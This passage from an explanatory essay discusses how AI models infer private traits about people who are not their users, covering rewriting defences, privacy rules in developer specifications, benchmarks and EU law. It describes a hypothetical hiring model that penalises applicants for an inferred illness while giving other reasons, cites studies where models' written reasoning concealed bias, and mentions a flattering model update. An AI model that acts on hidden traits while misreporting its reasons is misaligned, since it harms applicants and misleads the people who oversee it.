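People usually can't rewrite what others write about them, and a tool that protects the author may leave everyone else in the text exposed. Oh and colleagues tested this on court judgments, which mentioned about four people each. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the rewriting loop to protect the person who had brought the case, it protected 47% of that person's details but only 36% of the details of everyone in the document. When asked to redact everyone's personal details, the same model protected 65% of them.

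In short online posts, the loop protected people in general better than it protected the author. The people in these posts often have connected lives, so one edit can protect several of them. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides something about both the author and Lisa.

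## Limiting what a model may say or do with an inference

Lisa cannot edit what a friend writes about her, and she may never know that the friend gave the text to a model. The model's developer could still try to limit what the model does with the text, by training it not to state inferences about her, not to act on them, or not to form them at all. These are different safeguards, since a model might not mention a trait it has inferred but still treat her differently because of it.

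### A recommendation that depends on an unspoken trait

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose among 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 100 of whom have a chronic illness. None of the 100 mentions it, but their applications contain clues, such as gaps between jobs or volunteering for a patients' charity. The model recommends 60% of the healthy applicants for interview and 30% of the ill ones. Its written reasons refer to "continuity of experience", and it declines to answer if the employer asks whether an applicant is ill.

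The model never outputs the trait, but illness still halves an applicant's chance of an interview. The recommendations also reveal information about health, because 70 of the 430 people the model rejects are ill. An observer who knows how the model behaves can raise their estimate of the chance that a rejected applicant is ill from 10% to 16%. The erasure methods aim to make the model's representation of each applicant independent of health. If they succeeded, the model could neither output the trait nor base its recommendations on it.

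In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave models job applications with different signs of race and sex. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models could infer race from an applicant's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Instructions to avoid discrimination had worked in simpler tests but failed in these. Editing the models' internal representations, by a method related to LEACE, cut the differences to less than 2.5 points in every test.

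Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found a bias against Black speakers in an earlier experiment, reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They asked language models to decide imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 69% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62% of those who spoke standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed the effect of dialect.

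Companies can also hide an inference. Duhigg reported that Target mixed coupons for baby products with advertisements for unrelated goods, such as lawn mowers, so that pregnant customers would not notice that it had inferred they were pregnant.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new section covers what models may do with information from earlier conversations, files and other tools. As quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not "use or mention context merely because it is available", so the rule covers actions as well as statements. A model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and answer fully and accurately when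 asked how it used such information. That last rule helps users but not, for example, a job applicant, who isn't the user of the employer's model and has no chance to ask.

*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an OpenAI example in which a woman who once told ChatGPT that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. Leaving out the word "pregnant" may not be enough, because a colleague could guess if the message proposes swapping a sushi and wine bar for somewhere with cooked food and good soft drinks.

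In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with an older one. He notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Another addition bars models from getting round a prohibition indirectly. On a natural reading, a model that may not reveal a trait may not reveal it through a recommendation either. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The pregnancy example has an obvious answer, since hardly anyone would want the message to mention the pregnancy.

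The October 2025 version has a specific privacy rule, in which OpenAI (2025) told models not to answer "requests for private or sensitive information about people", even if the information is somewhere online. All four of the rule's examples concern contact details or other recorded facts, and none involves working out a trait from clues. OpenAI also gave examples of requests that models should not refuse: providing a city mayor's office telephone number, listing local estate agents, and turning a user-supplied alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and telephone numbers.

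Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests Claude should consider. Lisa would be in the second group. Privacy is one of many values Claude should weigh, and protecting it is not one of the constitution's few absolute rules. Anthropic also considers excessive caution a real problem, and it lists refusing a reasonable request by "citing possible but highly unlikely harms" as one example.

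### How often models follow such rules

When OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could listen to speech, in 2024, it published figures on what the model would infer from a person's voice. OpenAI had trained it to refuse to guess traits such as race, religion or intelligence, but to give a cautious answer about accent. According to the system card, an early version responded correctly to 60% of test requests and the released version to 84%. Another test asked the model to identify speakers. It was supposed to refuse if only the voice revealed who was speaking, but to answer if the words were a famous quotation. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and answered 83% of those it should have answered.

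Refusals were much rarer when people asked models about the writer of a text. In 2023 experiments on Reddit profiles, Staab and others found that Google's PaLM 2 models blocked about 11% of requests, often because the posts dealt with upsetting subjects, while other companies' models blocked none. In this year's tests of the TRACE defence, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly inferred about 70% of traits from unprotected comments, so they cannot have refused very often.

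A published rule is weak evidence of what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own rules, found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

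### Contextual integrity as a standard

KIberblick reports that the current Model Spec calls for "contextual integrity", Nissenbaum's theory of proper flows of information. Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, and the doctor may tell a specialist on the same terms. Telling the patient's employer would be an improper flow, even though the information is the same.

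The theory suits inferences about outsiders because it applies regardless of whose records a model learned from. If a model infers Maria's illness and reports it to her insurer, we can ask whether an insurer should receive such information from such a source. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that data protection laws in the United States, the EU, Canada and China instead base their restrictions on categories of data.

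Researchers have begun to test models against this standard. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), a team including Microsoft researchers had a model, before writing anything, list each flow of information that a task would involve and judge whether it was proper. On tasks such as drafting emails, this reduced improper disclosures from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, with little effect on how well the models did the tasks. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training models on about 700 invented examples also reduced improper disclosures, including on a separate test with human labels.

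Small failure rates add up with repeated use. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 facts each and a series of writing tasks for different recipients. After one task, GPT-5 had improperly disclosed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model disclosed different facts on different runs. Asking models to be careful about privacy made them withhold too much in some cases and too little in others.

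All these tests measure whether a model repeats facts it was given. They do not show how it would handle an inferred trait, which may not correspond to any single sentence it could leave out. The tests also need someone to decide which information flows are proper, and people disagree about that. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) warns that applying the framework by rote does little to advance understanding.

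### What would make a refusal policy a guarantee

A guarantee would have to cover everything the model produces, including recommendations, actions and refusals. Let T be the complete record of its outputs about a person. The guarantee would require

Pr[T = t | the person has the trait] ≤ e^ν × Pr[T = t | the person does not]

for every possible record t, and the same with the two sides exchanged. It would have to hold however many questions an observer asks, however indirect they are, and however the observer chooses them in the light of earlier answers. The probabilities range over the people in a population as well as the model's own randomness. This is inferential privacy applied to a whole history of use. It limits what an observer learns from the outputs alone, which is also the position of a user who pastes in someone's text but cannot interpret the clues in it.

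The hiring model refuses to answer any direct question about health, but it fails any strict version of this test. It recommends healthy applicants twice as often as ill ones, so e^ν must be at least 2 for a single recommendation. If the model turns an applicant down for all five jobs they apply for, the probability that they are ill rises from 10% to 65%, assuming the decisions are independent given the applicant's health.

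Refusing to answer can also reveal information about a person. Suppose a model declines to discuss the health of 90% of the people who are ill and 30% of those who are well, because it becomes more cautious when it finds signs of illness. A refusal then triples the odds that the person is ill, which raises a probability of 10% to 25%. A model avoids this if its decision to refuse depends only on the question and not on anything about the person.

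A test of refusals measures something much narrower. Suppose a developer asks 3,000 questions about people's health, drawn at random from a larger set, and the model refuses them all. The developer can then be 95% confident that the model would answer fewer than 0.1% of the questions in that set. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who asked 1,000 such questions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if failures are independent. People who want an answer also choose their own questions, and the test puts no limit on the failure rate for those. The test also counts any reply that doesn't state the trait as a success, so the hiring model would get a perfect score.

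Restricting the form of a system's output gives a crude bound on what an observer can learn from it. A single yes-or-no answer about each person can at most double an observer's chance of correctly guessing any fact about them. For a trait with ten equally likely values, the chance could rise from 10% to at most 20%. For a yes-or-no trait that half of people have, it could rise from 50% to 100%, so the bound is useless. A chatbot can give so many different replies that the bound is useless for other traits too.

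### Training a model to hide a property of its data

Training a model's outputs can hide some statistical facts. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, June 2026) studied models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. Women were the patients in 30%, 50% or 70% of the conversations. An attacker could estimate the true share to within about 4 percentage points on average by having a model write new conversations and counting the women in them.

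Huang and colleagues then used alignment training to make the model write about women and men equally often. In this kind of training, developers teach a finished model to favour some outputs over others. They tested the model with prompts they had not used in the training. The attacker's average error rose to 12 points when they trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and to 8 points when they trained it with rewards. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of about 13 points. The model remained about as good at answering medical questions.

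This result concerns the share of women in the training data, which is the kind of fact that attribute privacy protects, not the traits of outsiders. The defence changes how often the model writes about women. Huang and colleagues expect it to work against a second attack, which counts telltale words, provided the words the model associates with women and with men stay much the same. But a model can use those associations to infer a stranger's sex from their writing, so the defence doesn't protect outsiders.

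The defence also leaves traces of the property it is meant to hide. Before it was applied, the frequency of the word "her" in a model's outputs correlated at 0.92 with the share of women in its training data. Afterwards the correlation was still at least 0.90 with either method. Huang and colleagues tested the defence against two known attacks and offer no proof that it works against others.

### Legal rules on inferred data

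Some laws forbid certain inferences. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from marketing or using systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act makes exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

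The ban would apply to a company that used a network like Wang and Kosinski's to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs. It would not apply to a model that inferred it from Facebook Likes or written comments, because those are not biometric data. Health is not on the list of traits, so the ban does not cover a system that infers illness from a face.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers more kinds of data. It forbids organisations from processing data that reveal a person's health, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this ban broadly. In 2022 it ruled that the ban can cover publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner, because the name may indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2023 it ruled in a case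 about Meta that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. In 2024 it ruled that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer may have bought them for someone else.

These rulings protect outsiders, because the law covers anyone whose data an organisation processes, even if the organisation found the pattern without their data. An estimate of Maria's risk is personal data, although a statistic about smokers in general is not. The rulings also make it hard to say which data are sensitive, since a capable model can find hints about health in much ordinary information. A leaked draft of the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. The Commission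 dropped that change from the proposal it published in November 2025.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people too little control over what organisations infer about them. They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. An organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether its data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. In the hiring example, the employer would have to justify treating a gap between jobs as evidence about a candidate.

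The EU has not enacted this right, but two court rulings provide parts of it. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so legal limits on such decisions can apply to a company that only makes predictions. In 2025 it held that people subject to such decisions can demand an understandable explanation of how the organisation used their data to reach the result.

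### A rule on use and a mathematical bound

Insurance is a clear example of a rule that limits how an inference is used. After a 2011 ruling by the Court of Justice, European insurers had to stop charging men and women different premiums, even though they still know that young men have more car accidents and usually know each customer's sex.

A rule like this can fail if the insurer uses something correlated with sex instead. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and men's claims cost €600 a year on average while women's cost €400. Half of all customers drive sports cars, and men make up 80% of sports-car drivers and 20% of other drivers. If the insurer charged each group of drivers its average cost, sports-car drivers would pay €560 and other drivers €440. Men would then pay €72 more than women on average, even if the type of car had no effect on accidents. The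 Commission's guidance addresses this by allowing factors correlated with sex, such as engine size, only if they affect risk in their own right.

A mathematical bound can be stricter, because it limits how much the price depends on the trait, directly or indirectly, but it doesn't take into account whether the dependence is justified. It also permits arbitrary treatment. An employer who chose applicants by tossing a coin would reveal nothing about anyone's health and would satisfy the bound with ν = 0. So would a model that overestimated people's incomes at random, even if some of them lost a benefit as a result. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would help those people, because it requires the inference to be reliable.

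A law can let Maria's doctor use the link between smoking and disease but stop her insurer from using it. Adding enough noise to a study to hide the link from the insurer would hide it from the doctor too. The law also applies no matter where the insurer learned the pattern. A bound covers only the release it was written for, but it holds even against people willing to break the law.

Enforcing a rule on use requires someone to detect violations. Maria sees only her own premium, and a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. An auditor could submit job applications that differ only in the clues to illness and compare interview rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 60% and 30%, the auditor would need about 40 applications of each kind. If the rates were 51% and 49%, the auditor would need nearly 10,000 of each, although a gap of that size could still affect thousands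 of people if many employers used the same model.

The EU's data protection regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so it generally does not stop a curious neighbour from pasting Lisa's posts into a chatbot and asking whether she is pregnant. Her privacy then depends largely on whether the model refuses to answer.
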